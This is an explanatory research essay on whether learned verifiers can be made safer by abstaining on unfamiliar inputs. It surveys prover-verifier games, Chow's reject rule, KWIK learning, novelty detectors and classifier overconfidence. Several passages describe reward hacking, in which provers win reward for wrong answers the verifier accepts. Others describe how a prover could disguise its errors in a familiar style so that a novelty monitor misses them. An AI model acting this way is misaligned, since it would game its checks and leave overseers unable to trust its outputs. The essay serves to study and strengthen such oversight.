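# Whether Detecting Unfamiliar Inputs Is Easier Than Judging Correctness Under Adversarial Pressure

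## The question and the terms it needs

A verifier is a model that accepts or rejects an answer, or scores how likely the answer is to be correct. Developers use verifiers to grade solutions to mathematics problems, check code and screen chatbot conversations for harm. They also use them in training, where the system that writes the answers, called the prover, receives a reward whenever the verifier accepts an answer. A verifier trained on examples will sometimes accept a wrong answer, and the prover then receives the same reward as for a correct one.

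One proposed remedy is for the verifier to judge only the answers that resemble its training data and abstain on the rest. Those would go to a slower or more expensive check, such as a human reader. This would help only if recognising an unfamiliar input is easier than telling right answers from wrong ones, and stays easier while a prover searches for inputs that get past both tests.

### Why nobody can list the errors in advance

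The prover–verifier game is a small formal model of this setting. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) adapted it from the theory of interactive proofs. The verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover earns reward when the verifier answers yes, whatever the truth. The protocol is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier when the correct answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the correct answer is no. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the game to language models and grade-school mathematics, with a "helpful" prover that earns reward for convincing correct solutions and a "sneaky" one that earns it for convincing incorrect solutions. A variant in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled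 Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates solving the problem from writing the checkable proof. Anil and colleagues proved that the original game has the desired equilibria when the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover responds, but not when the prover commits first. Verifier-first is also the realistic order, since a prover in training optimises against an existing verifier.

Soundness is a claim about every prover and every problem. A common argument holds that this makes verification hard, because the verifier has to be right about any input an adversary might choose, while whoever writes an answer only has to produce one. In the textbook example, anyone can write a program that halts, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts. Critics reply that nobody has to decide the hard cases, because the recipient can send back any program that does not obviously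 halt. This is a fair reply, and it already describes a policy of abstention. The policy fails if someone writes a program that appears certain to halt but doesn't.

A builder who instead collects the verifier's errors and trains them away may miss the ones that matter, because those may not exist until a prover finds them. Kirchner and colleagues attacked their verifiers with three differently rewarded sneaky provers and concede there is "no simple way" to test a verifier against all of them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, cite a case from inductive reasoning, where a model should infer a general rule from labelled examples. Models trained on the verifier's reward often skipped the rule and listed the label of each example, and the verifier accepted this because it checked only the labels.

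Moya and colleagues also worked out when such errors spread. Let *p* be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The reward depends only on *p*, while correct answers make up *p*(1 − *q*) of the total. If training raises *p* from 60% to 70% and *q* from 10% to 30%, the reward rises but correct answers fall from 54% to 49%. This happens whenever the loss from a higher *q* outweighs the gain from a higher *p*. Because the training record does not include true correctness, its prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients follow the same probability distribution whether every accepted answer is right or some are wrong. An alarm computed from that record would therefore go off equally often in both cases. Only outside information, such as an audit of some accepted answers, can distinguish them.

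Experiments also show this drift. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a weak verifier that agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of answers before training. During training, the verifier's rewards on medical and science questions rose sharply, while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. With a stronger verifier, at 92% agreement, the two scores rose together. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, describes a general mechanism in which training pushes the prover toward outputs the verifier misjudges, so a one-time correction stops working after the next round.

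All this concerns learned verifiers. A formal proof checker is guaranteed to be sound no matter how the prover was chosen, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out. Most questions people want to ask AI systems have no such checker.

### The simpler target

An input is familiar, or in-distribution, if the source of the verifier's training data could plausibly have produced it. It is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, if it comes from a different source. If the training data is in English, a conversation in Swahili is far out-of-distribution, while an English solution with one odd step may be very close to the training distribution. A novelty detector is a function that scores how unfamiliar each input is and flags those that score above a threshold.

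Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) present the current form of the proposal in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They pair a guard model, which classifies a conversation as safe or unsafe, with a detector that measures how far the conversation is from the training data. One of their scores, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the network's internal activations are from the average for familiar data, adjusted for how those activations spread in different directions. They set the threshold so that only 1% of familiar, safe conversations exceed it. Adding this score modestly raised the average share of unsafe conversations caught, from 38.8% to 44.8%, across eight test sets, seven of which contained kinds of conversation absent from the training data. It also flagged 98.4% of a set of harmless Swahili conversations, while the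 guard model alone had flagged none. Adding twenty Swahili examples to the detector's training data cut that to 7.6%. The experiment did not include anyone shaping conversations to evade the detector.

The best argument for expecting the detector to have the easier job is that it needs so little information. It can work without labels. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) present an algorithm that chooses which inputs to reject using only unlabelled training and test inputs. The detector also doesn't need a list of errors, since Feng and colleagues showed their detectors no unfamiliar examples during training. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes a related approach that looks for unusual behaviour inside a model "without assuming specific trigger mechanisms". Finally, the detector doesn't have to know the right answer, just as a teaching assistant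 who cannot solve a physics problem can still see that a student's solution uses a method the course never taught.

Another advantage of detecting unfamiliar inputs is that the target is fixed. The builder already has the training data and can study them for as long as she likes before any prover exists, whereas the set of errors depends on the prover and changes as the prover improves. The detector can also tolerate some false alarms, because flagging a good answer only leads to an extra check.

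Unfamiliarity differs from low confidence, because a model can be confident about an input wholly foreign to it. Many current systems abstain when the judge's confidence is low, and this check will not catch such an input. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), for example, a judge with low confidence first searches the web for evidence, then hands the case to a human if its confidence remains low. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that, for image classifiers, uncertainty about which known label to assign is a poor guide to whether the input belongs to any known class. Distance between features also misleads when familiar and unfamiliar inputs produce similar features.

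Even a detector that measures unfamiliarity perfectly makes the verifier safe only under two premises. The first is that the verifier judges familiar inputs mostly correctly. The result about training records shows why the argument needs this premise. If a detector has no information about correctness, an odd-looking answer is evidence of error only if errors tend to look odd. Being mostly correct also gives less protection than it seems to, because a 1% error rate on familiar inputs applies to answers drawn at random, and a prover can choose its answers. Goldwasser and colleagues observe that an adversary who has found one error can repeat it.

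The second premise is that the detector stays accurate when the prover optimises against it. The arguments for the simpler target don't support this premise. Easily collected data, no need for labels and a fixed target all make a detector easier to build, but a fixed target also helps the attacker.

### Measuring success, and a worked example

A verifier with a detector attached is a selective classifier, meaning a classifier that may abstain. Researchers have studied such classifiers since the 1950s. The verifier's coverage is the share of inputs on which it does not abstain, and a false acceptance is a wrong answer that it accepts. A verifier that abstains on everything has no false acceptances but also zero coverage, so both measures are needed to judge its performance.

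Suppose a verifier working alone would accept 1,000 answers. Of these, 900 are familiar and 100 are unfamiliar. If 45 of the familiar answers and 60 of the unfamiliar ones are wrong, the verifier makes 105 false acceptances. Now suppose we add a perfect novelty detector, which flags all 100 unfamiliar answers and nothing else. It removes 60 of the 105 errors but also sends 40 correct answers to the more resource-intensive check. Then suppose the prover learns to write all its wrong answers in a familiar style, while its correct answers stay the same.

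| | Answers still accepted | Wrong among them | Share wrong | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1,000 | 105 | 10.5% | 0 |
| Perfect detector, prover unchanged | 900 | 45 | 5.0% | 40 |
| Perfect detector, all errors familiar | 960 | 105 | 10.9% | 40 |

In the last row, the detector still flags every unfamiliar answer and no familiar one, but it removes no errors. Because it also discards 40 correct answers, the accepted answers are slightly worse as a group than they would be without it. The first premise has failed, since the verifier now gets 105 of 960 familiar answers wrong, up from 45 of 900. A prover could get the same result by breaking the second premise, if it disguised unfamiliar errors so that an imperfect detector scored them as familiar. The first failure calls for a better verifier, the second for a better detector.

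The detector helps in the middle row because 60% of the unfamiliar answers are wrong, compared with 5% of the familiar ones. If both groups had been wrong 10.5% of the time, flagging the 100 unfamiliar answers would have removed ten or eleven errors along with about ninety correct answers.

Researchers usually summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random unfamiliar input as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, and researchers also use it for other warning signals; *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports 0.76 for a judge's confidence as a sign of its own errors. But AUROC is an average over random inputs. A detector that scores 98 of 100 unfamiliar answers above every familiar one, and the other two below every familiar one, has an AUROC of 0.98. It is still useless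 against a prover that finds what those two have in common and produces only answers like them. The *Odds Law* paper defines a measure better suited here, the adversarial false-acceptance rate, which is the highest acceptance probability that any source of wrong answers could achieve against a fixed verifier. This rate is much harder to estimate because it depends on the best possible attack, and a tester only has the attacks she has tried.

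The practical substitute is an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines this as an attack built after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that defence. Against a verifier with a detector, the attacker must look for a wrong answer that the verifier accepts and the detector passes. Such tests are easy to do badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Surviving a weak attack is little evidence that a detector is robust, so the strength of the attack matters as much as the score.

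### Three senses of "easier"

"Easier" can mean that a task takes fewer examples to learn. Goldwasser and colleagues give a precise comparison. Let *n* be the number of training examples and *d* the VC dimension, a measure of how rich a family of rules the learner chooses from. When test inputs come from the same source as the training data, the error shrinks roughly as *d*/*n*. When test inputs may come from anywhere and the learner may abstain, the combined rate of errors on the new inputs and abstentions on familiar ones shrinks only as √(*d*/*n*), and they prove that no method does substantially better. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a 1% target takes about 100*d* examples when the source stays the same and 10,000*d* when it may change. The abstaining learner needs more examples, but it has a guarantee when the inputs change source, which a learner forced to answer every time cannot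 have.

"Easier" can also mean that the attacker gains less. In the worked example, the prover's adaptation raised false acceptances from 45 back to 105. A detector that held them to 60 would be worth having even if it were hard to train, and one that is trivial to train may still allow all 105. For altered images, researchers usually set a perturbation budget, a cap on how far the attacker may change an input, and measure how much damage the attacker can do within it. No such cap applies to a prover that writes its answers from scratch.

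The last sense of "easier" is needing less computation, and a task can become harder in this sense while becoming easier in another. Goldwasser and colleagues give two versions of their algorithm, one that uses the training labels and one that ignores them. The label-free version has similar guarantees, but at each step it must search over pairs of rules that agree on the training inputs and disagree on the test inputs, which requires a more powerful optimiser than ordinary training does. It may also reject inputs that the labelled version would keep.

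## Before 2017: the case for declining what was never learned

Engineers let classifiers abstain long before anyone worried about provers. In the 1950s, businesses wanted machines that could read printed characters on cheques and forms, and it was often cheaper to have a clerk check a smudged digit than to misread it. Chow (1957) used statistical decision theory to work out when such a machine should decline to name a character. His rule works well when a mark could be either of two characters but does little when it is neither, so the case for novelty detection had to come from other work.

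### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and an abstention costs *c*, which is less than ½. For an input *x*, let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that its true label is *y*. The best guess is the most probable label, and it is wrong with probability 1 − max *p*(*y* | *x*). Answering is worthwhile only if that chance of error is no greater than *c*. So the rule is:

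abstain on *x* if max *p*(*y* | *x*) < 1 − *c*.

With *c* = 0.2, the classifier answers when some label has a probability of at least 80%. No other rule makes fewer errors at the same rate of abstention, and *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) still presents it as optimal. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) showed how to calculate the error rate without labels, from how the abstention rate changes with the threshold. An input exactly at the threshold has a known chance of error, so when the threshold moves slightly, one can calculate how many errors the classifier avoids by rejecting the additional inputs. Adding these up gives the error rate.

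All this assumes the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

Inputs from outside the known classes cause a worse problem. Suppose a machine tells two characters apart by one measurement, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on −1 for the first character and +1 for the second. If both are equally common, the odds in favour of the second are *e*^(2*x*) to 1. At *c* = 0.2, the machine abstains between about −0.69 and 0.69, where the label is in doubt. An ink blot that measures 10 is nine standard deviations from the nearer average, so the machine has almost certainly never processed anything like it. But the odds in favour of the second character are about 485 million to one, so under Chow's rule the machine accepts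 the blot as that character. The arithmetic is correct if every mark on the page is one of the two characters. The rule uses probabilities that only compare the labels with each other, so the improbability of the input itself cancels out.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls these two reasons to abstain ambiguity and novelty, and puts Chow's work under ambiguity. An input is ambiguous if inputs like it carry different labels, or if the true rule is too complicated for the kind of model in use. More training data doesn't help in either case. Novelty is a lack of data, so a builder can respond by collecting some.

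The distinction also affects system design. A novelty detector only has to compare an input with the training set, so it can run as a separate filter in front of any existing classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues count this as a practical advantage but add that such a filter often rejects the wrong inputs, because it has no information about where the classifier makes mistakes.

*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) gives Chow's rule its present form, which makes that missing information explicit. It treats each input as a test between two hypotheses, that the classifier is right about it and that the classifier is wrong. Let *p*_c(*x*) be the density of the inputs the classifier gets right and *p*_w(*x*) the density of those it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the ratio *p*_c(*x*)/*p*_w(*x*) is the best score for deciding when to abstain, because a threshold on it allows the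 fewest false acceptances at any given rate of needless abstention. The ratio increases with the probability that the classifier is right about *x*, so the result agrees with Chow's.

Heng and Soh prove that a neural network's highest output probability is an optimal score if it matches the true chance of being correct, but note that modern networks often don't meet this condition. One of their alternatives compares an input's distance to the training examples the classifier got right with its distance to those it got wrong. This requires labels to identify the mistakes.

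In the worked example in the previous section, the unfamiliar answers included 40 of the 895 correct ones and 60 of the 105 wrong ones. Their ratio is (40/895)/(60/105), or about 0.08, against about 2.2 for the familiar answers, so the optimal rule abstains on the unfamiliar ones first. Once the prover has moved all its errors into a familiar style, the same rule would accept the unfamiliar answers first. The best score therefore changes when the prover changes *p*_w.

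### One-class estimation and Vapnik's advice

The most direct way to recognise unfamiliar inputs would be to estimate the density of the training data everywhere and flag any input where it is low. This is very hard for images or text, which have thousands of dimensions. Vladimir Vapnik, one of the founders of statistical learning theory, argued that when solving a problem, one should avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step. Finding where most of the data lie doesn't require knowing how dense they are at every point.

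Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues followed this advice in a 2001 paper on estimating the support of a distribution, which roughly means the region where its data fall. Their method needs only examples of the familiar class. It starts from a kernel, a function *k*(*x*, *x*′) that measures how similar two inputs are. An optimiser gives each training input *x*ᵢ a weight αᵢ, often zero, and sets a threshold ρ. The detector flags a new input *x* if its weighted similarity to the training inputs is too low:

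flag *x* if Σ αᵢ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*) < ρ.

The kernel maps the inputs into a space of many dimensions, and the optimiser finds a flat boundary that separates them from the origin by as wide a margin as possible. The builder chooses ν, the maximum fraction of training inputs that can fall on the wrong side, say 5%.

Schölkopf and colleagues also bounded how often new inputs from the same source as the training data would fall outside a slightly enlarged version of the region, which limits false alarms. There is no matching limit on misses, because the number of unfamiliar inputs that fall inside the region depends on where they come from, and even a very large training set contains no data about that.

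Similarly, a method can learn to apply Chow's rule without learning the probabilities themselves. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that at *c* = 0.2, the decision depends only on whether a label's probability exceeds 0.8, so probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

Vapnik's advice is the best early argument that novelty is the simpler target, but it can also count against novelty detection. A builder who wants to avoid false acceptances needs to know where the verifier is right. Estimating where the training data lie is a different problem, and solving it first could be an unnecessary intermediate step. It is still practical because the builder has the training data but can't fit *p*_w to mistakes that no prover has made yet.

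### "Knows what it knows"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) approaches abstention from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trying actions. In the opening example, an agent must find the lowest-cost route through a small road network. Each road has three features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. After one trip, the agent knows that a road with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1. An ordinary regression might settle on weights of 1, 1 and 1, which fit these data perfectly. The agent would then keep taking a route that costs 13 and never discover that another costs 12.

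A more careful learner works out which costs follow from what it has seen. A road with features [0, 1, 1] must cost 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the weights are, even though the agent has never used it. A road with features [0, 0, 1] could cost anything, so the agent should try it to find out.

Li and colleagues turned this into a general framework called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows". The learner and a possibly hostile environment are both given a set *H* of hypotheses. The environment picks one as the truth and can then choose any input in each round. The learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know". A single prediction that is off by more than a tolerance ε fails the entire run, and the probability of a failed run must be at most δ. If the learner abstains, it sees the output, possibly with noise. The number of abstentions must stay within a bound that depends on ε, δ and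 *H*.

When *H* is finite and there is no noise, a very simple method works, which Li and colleagues call the enumeration algorithm:

1. Keep a list of every hypothesis that agrees with all the outputs seen so far.
2. For each new input, compute what every hypothesis on the list predicts.
3. If they all agree, give that prediction.
4. If they disagree, abstain, look at the true output and strike off every hypothesis that got it wrong.

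This learner never makes an error as long as the truth is in *H*. The true hypothesis always matches the observed output, so it stays on the list, and when the whole list agrees, it agrees with the truth. Each abstention removes at least one hypothesis, because two of them disagreed and at most one can have been right. Since the true hypothesis is never removed, the learner abstains at most |*H*| − 1 times. Both guarantees hold however the environment chooses its inputs, even if an adversary picks the most confusing one every time.

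Li and colleagues illustrate the method with a bar. One patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who they are and wants to predict whether each night's group will fight. With ten patrons there are 10 × 9 = 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the enumeration algorithm abstains at most 89 times. (The paper gives the slightly looser bound of *n*(*n* − 1), or 90.) A learner that only memorised the outcome for each group could abstain up to 1,024 times, once for every possible group.

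Even 89 is too pessimistic. A group of *k* patrons leads to a fight under *k*(10 − *k*) of the 90 pairs, those with the instigator inside and the peacemaker outside. This number is at least nine whenever the outcome depends on which pair is correct, so the first abstention always removes at least nine pairs. With luck, the owner needs only two abstentions. If Ann comes alone and there is a fight, she is the instigator, and nine pairs remain. If she comes with Bob the next night and there is no fight, Bob is the peacemaker, and the owner can now predict the outcome for all 1,024 possible groups.

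This is a strong guarantee for a verifier. It covers any inputs a prover chooses, however strange, and requires a limited number of human answers.

But the guarantee holds only if the truth is in *H*, a condition learning theorists call realizability. Suppose the bar has two peacemakers, Bob and Carol. After the same two nights, the owner's list contains only the pair Ann and Bob. When Ann comes with Carol, the learner wrongly predicts a fight with complete confidence. It can't correct this error, because in the KWIK protocol the learner sees outputs only when it abstains, and with one hypothesis left it never abstains again. Li and colleagues list the case where the truth lies outside *H* as an open problem.

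### What zero errors cost

Noise slows learning even when there is only one number to learn. To estimate a coin's chance of landing heads to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, Li and colleagues' algorithm abstains (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) times before its first prediction. For an estimate within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence, that is about 185 abstentions.

Some families of rules can require far more abstentions. One example is the family of rules that hold only if every condition on some unknown list is met, with *n* conditions to choose from. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can answer "false" whenever it is unsure, and will learn the rule after at most *n* + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner has to abstain instead, and Li and colleagues note that it may need on the order of 2^(*n*/2) abstentions. For 40 conditions, that is roughly a million abstentions, compared with at most 41 mistakes.

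Other families can't be learned in this setting, and Goldwasser and colleagues observe that these include even intervals on a line. Suppose an input is positive exactly when it falls within some unknown interval, and the environment presents 1, 2, 3 and so on, all of them negative. At every step, the interval might be a tiny one around the next number or lie somewhere else entirely, so the learner has to keep abstaining forever.

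Demanding zero errors is enough to make learning with abstention difficult, even without an adversary. In 1988, Rivest and Sloan asked for a learner that makes no errors on test inputs and rarely abstains. Goldwasser and colleagues recount that Kivinen showed in 1990 that meeting this demand takes exponentially many examples even for rectangles, with training and test inputs drawn from the same uniform distribution. Later work relaxed the demand. Goldwasser and colleagues mention a 2010 result by Sayedi and colleagues on trading mistakes against abstentions, and their own PQ learning tolerates a few errors and lets the learner see unlabelled test inputs.

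### Rare inputs and undetermined labels

Schölkopf's detector and the KWIK learner both decline what they never learned, but they use different criteria. The detector abstains when an input is rare, whatever its label, while the KWIK learner abstains when past data leave the label undetermined, even if the input is common. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) gives the standard formal version of the second criterion. It defines the disagreement region of a set of hypotheses as all inputs on which at least two of them differ. The region shrinks as new labels rule out hypotheses.

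A rarity detector and a KWIK learner can disagree about which inputs to flag. Suppose a learner must predict whether an exam script passes from its mark out of 100, and knows only that there is some fixed pass mark. Almost all past scripts scored between 40 and 60. Everyone with 49 or less failed, everyone with 51 or more passed, and by chance nobody scored 50. A new script with a mark of 50 is typical, but the data don't settle whether it passes, because they fit a pass mark of either 50 or 51. A script with a mark of 98 is very unusual, but it passes either way. A rarity detector would flag the 98 and not the 50, while a KWIK learner would correctly flag the 50 and not the 98.

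It is right only because of what it assumes, though. If the examiners might also void marks above 95 on suspicion of cheating, the possible rules give different results for 98, and the learner should abstain there too. A rarity detector needs some measure of similarity but no list of possible rules, so it can flag the 98 without any information about how examiners behave. Nobody can list the candidate rules for whether a mathematical proof is correct or a piece of advice is harmful, so a builder who wants to catch undetermined labels usually has to use rarity as a proxy. The proxy works when the plausible rules agree close to the training data and diverge far from it. It misses cases like the script that scored 50, and a prover looking for errors has every reason to search for more of them.

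### Inductive ambiguity identification

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and two colleagues, 2016) brought the second meaning into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their operators intend. All four worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. They call the problem inductive ambiguity identification, a name from earlier MIRI work. They want a system to notice when its training data don't settle how to classify a new case, and to ask a human.

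They illustrate this with an old parable about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did very well, but researchers then noticed that it had learned to recognise the weather, because all the Soviet tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. A KWIK learner with one hypothesis about tank type and another about brightness would abstain on a sunny picture of an American tank, because the two hypotheses disagree. A rarity detector might well miss this picture, since sunshine and American tanks are both common in the training set and only the combination is new. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk about the same research programme, gives the similar example of a classifier trained on house cats and dogs, which has no way to infer whether a wild cat counts as a cat.

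Taylor and colleagues wanted a guarantee that, after some period, the system would make no significant mistakes. A single error might be catastrophic, so they ruled out methods such as conformal prediction, which gives a set of labels that contains the right one about 95% of the time. KWIK came closest, but they saw the same problems that Li and colleagues had left unsolved. Efficient algorithms existed only for simple hypothesis classes, such as small finite sets and linear rules with few dimensions. One extension handled some cases where the truth lies outside *H*, but the number of labels it needed could grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for linear rules.

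The talk says more bluntly that realizability fails. A learner's hypotheses have to fit inside the learner, so they won't include the actual universe. MIRI proposed replacing realizability with a "grain of truth" assumption. If *P* is the ideal prior probability over possible rules and *Q* is the learner's, then for some fixed *k*, *Q*(*f*) must be at least *P*(*f*)/*k* for every rule *f*. The learner may be badly wrong about how likely a rule is, but it can't have dismissed a likely one. The talk reports only initial results under this assumption, for particular settings such as online supervised learning.

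Taylor and colleagues also addressed rarity, under the name "conservative concepts". A system trained to tell 10,000 screwdrivers from 10,000 other objects, and then asked to make a screwdriver, might produce an absurdly tiny one because it is cheap to make and still passes the classifier. They wanted a narrower concept that excludes such edge cases but still admits more than the original 10,000 screwdrivers. One suggestion combines the two meanings of novelty by accepting only objects that are unambiguously screwdrivers given the data. Another is to compress each object to its most important features, for example with an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input from a short summary), and require new objects to match the training examples on those features. They doubted this would be enough, because the autoencoder might have adversarial examples of its own, bizarre objects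 whose summaries look normal.

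## From 2015: detectors miss unfamiliar inputs that nobody disguised

Taylor and colleagues worried about bizarre objects that look normal to a neural network. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had already produced such objects in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). Their "fooling images" were unrecognisable to people, but image classifiers labelled them with near certainty.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune started from random images and altered them slightly at random, keeping a new version whenever the classifier gave it a higher probability for some class than it had given any earlier image. In fewer than 50 rounds, this produced unrecognisable images that a classifier of handwritten digits identified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. A classifier trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with images resembling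 television static, and its median confidence in them reached only 22%. When a small program drew regular patterns instead, the median rose to 88%, about the same as for real photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues think this happens because a classifier learns only the boundaries between its classes. The region it assigns to a class can extend far beyond that class's examples, and it gives high confidence to any image deep inside that region, whatever the image looks like. Their image classified as a starfish had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, which was enough to separate it from the other 999 classes.

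They also tried the obvious fix of adding the fooling images to the training set as a separate class. This failed for digits, where new fooling images still reached 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, the median confidence of new fooling images fell from 88% to 12%, but the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the same kind of drawing program into the "fooling" class. It had learned to recognise the program's style, which is much narrower than recognising unfamiliar images in general.

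An optimiser had to search for these images, although it only had to raise a classifier's confidence, not evade a detector. Researchers soon found failures that occurred without such a search.

### Scores from a trained classifier

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested a simple detector on ordinary data. For an input *x*, a classifier computes a logit *f*ₖ(*x*) for each class *k*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each *e*^*f*ₖ(*x*) by their sum over all classes. The detector flags the input if the largest of these probabilities is low.

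As a direct measure of confidence, this probability is poor. A digit classifier gave random noise an average of 91%. But real digits usually scored even higher, so the AUROC was still 0.90. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same score to find the classifier's own mistakes on familiar inputs, which allows a rough comparison of the two tasks:

| Familiar data | AUROC for the classifier's errors | AUROC for unfamiliar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
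|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.97 | 0.91 | Other characters, photographs, noise |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 0.93 | 0.96 | Scenes, noise |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 0.87 | 0.90 | Scenes, noise |
| Film reviews | 0.82 | 0.94 | Product reviews, critics' snippets |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.89 | 0.75 | Posts on five other subjects |
| News stories, 6 subjects | 0.89 | 0.92 | Stories on two other subjects |
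| News stories, 40 subjects | 0.91 | 0.95 | Stories on twelve other subjects |
| Newspaper sentences | 0.96 | 0.80 | Tweets |
| Newspaper sentences | 0.96 | 0.61 | Blog posts |

Unfamiliar inputs were easier to spot than errors for five of the eight kinds of familiar data and harder for the other three. The worst result came from blog posts, which Hendrycks and Gimpel describe as unusually close to the newspaper text. A score designed to detect unfamiliar inputs might do better, so the table doesn't show which task is easier in general. It does show that unfamiliar inputs aren't always easier to spot than errors, even when they are random and there is no adversary.

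Later detectors use information that softmax discards. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so with two classes, logits of 10 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and −6. The energy score, −log Σₖ *e*^*f*ₖ(*x*), where *f*ₖ(*x*) is the logit for class *k*, also depends on the logits' overall level. It is about −10 for the first pair and −2 for the second, and a higher score means the input is treated as less familiar.

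The Mahalanobis distance, which Feng and colleagues also used, ignores the logits and works on the features, the internal activations just before the network's last layer. Let *e*(*x*) be the features of an input, μ_c their average for class *c*, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how features vary within classes. The score is

min over *c* of (*e*(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e*(*x*) − μ_c).

A gap of 3 units adds 1 to this score in a direction where the standard deviation is 3, but adds 36 in a direction where it is 0.5.

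### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a very common kind of network, confidence almost always approaches 100% as inputs move away from the data. Such a network's units apply the ReLU function, max(0, *t*), and its other operations are linear, so the network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

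Now take an input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and return to it later. As there are only finitely many, the line must eventually enter a region and stay there. With two classes, the logits in that last region are *a*₁α + *b*₁ and *a*₂α + *b*₂, and the confidence in class 1 is

1 / (1 + *e*^−[(*a*₁ − *a*₂)α + (*b*₁ − *b*₂)]).

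As α grows, the confidence in class 1 approaches 1 if *a*₁ is greater than *a*₂, and the confidence in class 2 approaches 1 if *a*₁ is smaller. For example, if *a*₁ − *a*₂ = 0.5 and *b*₁ = *b*₂, the confidence in class 1 is 73% at α = 2, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. The argument fails only if the two slopes are exactly equal, which hardly ever happens in a trained network. The ink blot in the previous section got its extreme odds in the same way.

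The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore multiplied random noise images by a growing factor until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for digits and 8.1 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. When they forced the pixels back into the allowed range, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

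A classifier that adds up similarities to its training examples, using kernels like Schölkopf's, doesn't have this problem. Far from all the examples, every similarity is close to zero, so the class probabilities become nearly equal. The overconfidence comes from the architecture and isn't inherent to classification.

Changing the training also helps, but mostly for inputs that are plainly different. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise and on the worst variations they could find near it. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against photographs of house numbers rose from 0.850 to 0.981. Against CIFAR-100, whose small photographs are similar but show other things, it barely changed, from 0.856 to 0.852. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) offers a more direct fix by adding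 an extra class whose probability provably exceeds the others far from the data. This helps a verifier little if the wrong answers it receives look much like its training examples.

### Generative models prefer the wrong images

Unlike a classifier, a generative model is trained to estimate how common an input is. Nguyen and colleagues had suggested that it might therefore recognise fooling images by their low probability. They left the idea untested because generative models in 2014 could not yet handle large images.

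Four years later, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried it with ordinary photographs. They trained Glow, a model that calculates exact probability densities, on CIFAR-10 and then gave it house numbers from the SVHN data set. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each pixel value, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits and the house numbers 2.389. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, and the model gave a typical house number a density around 2^3300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

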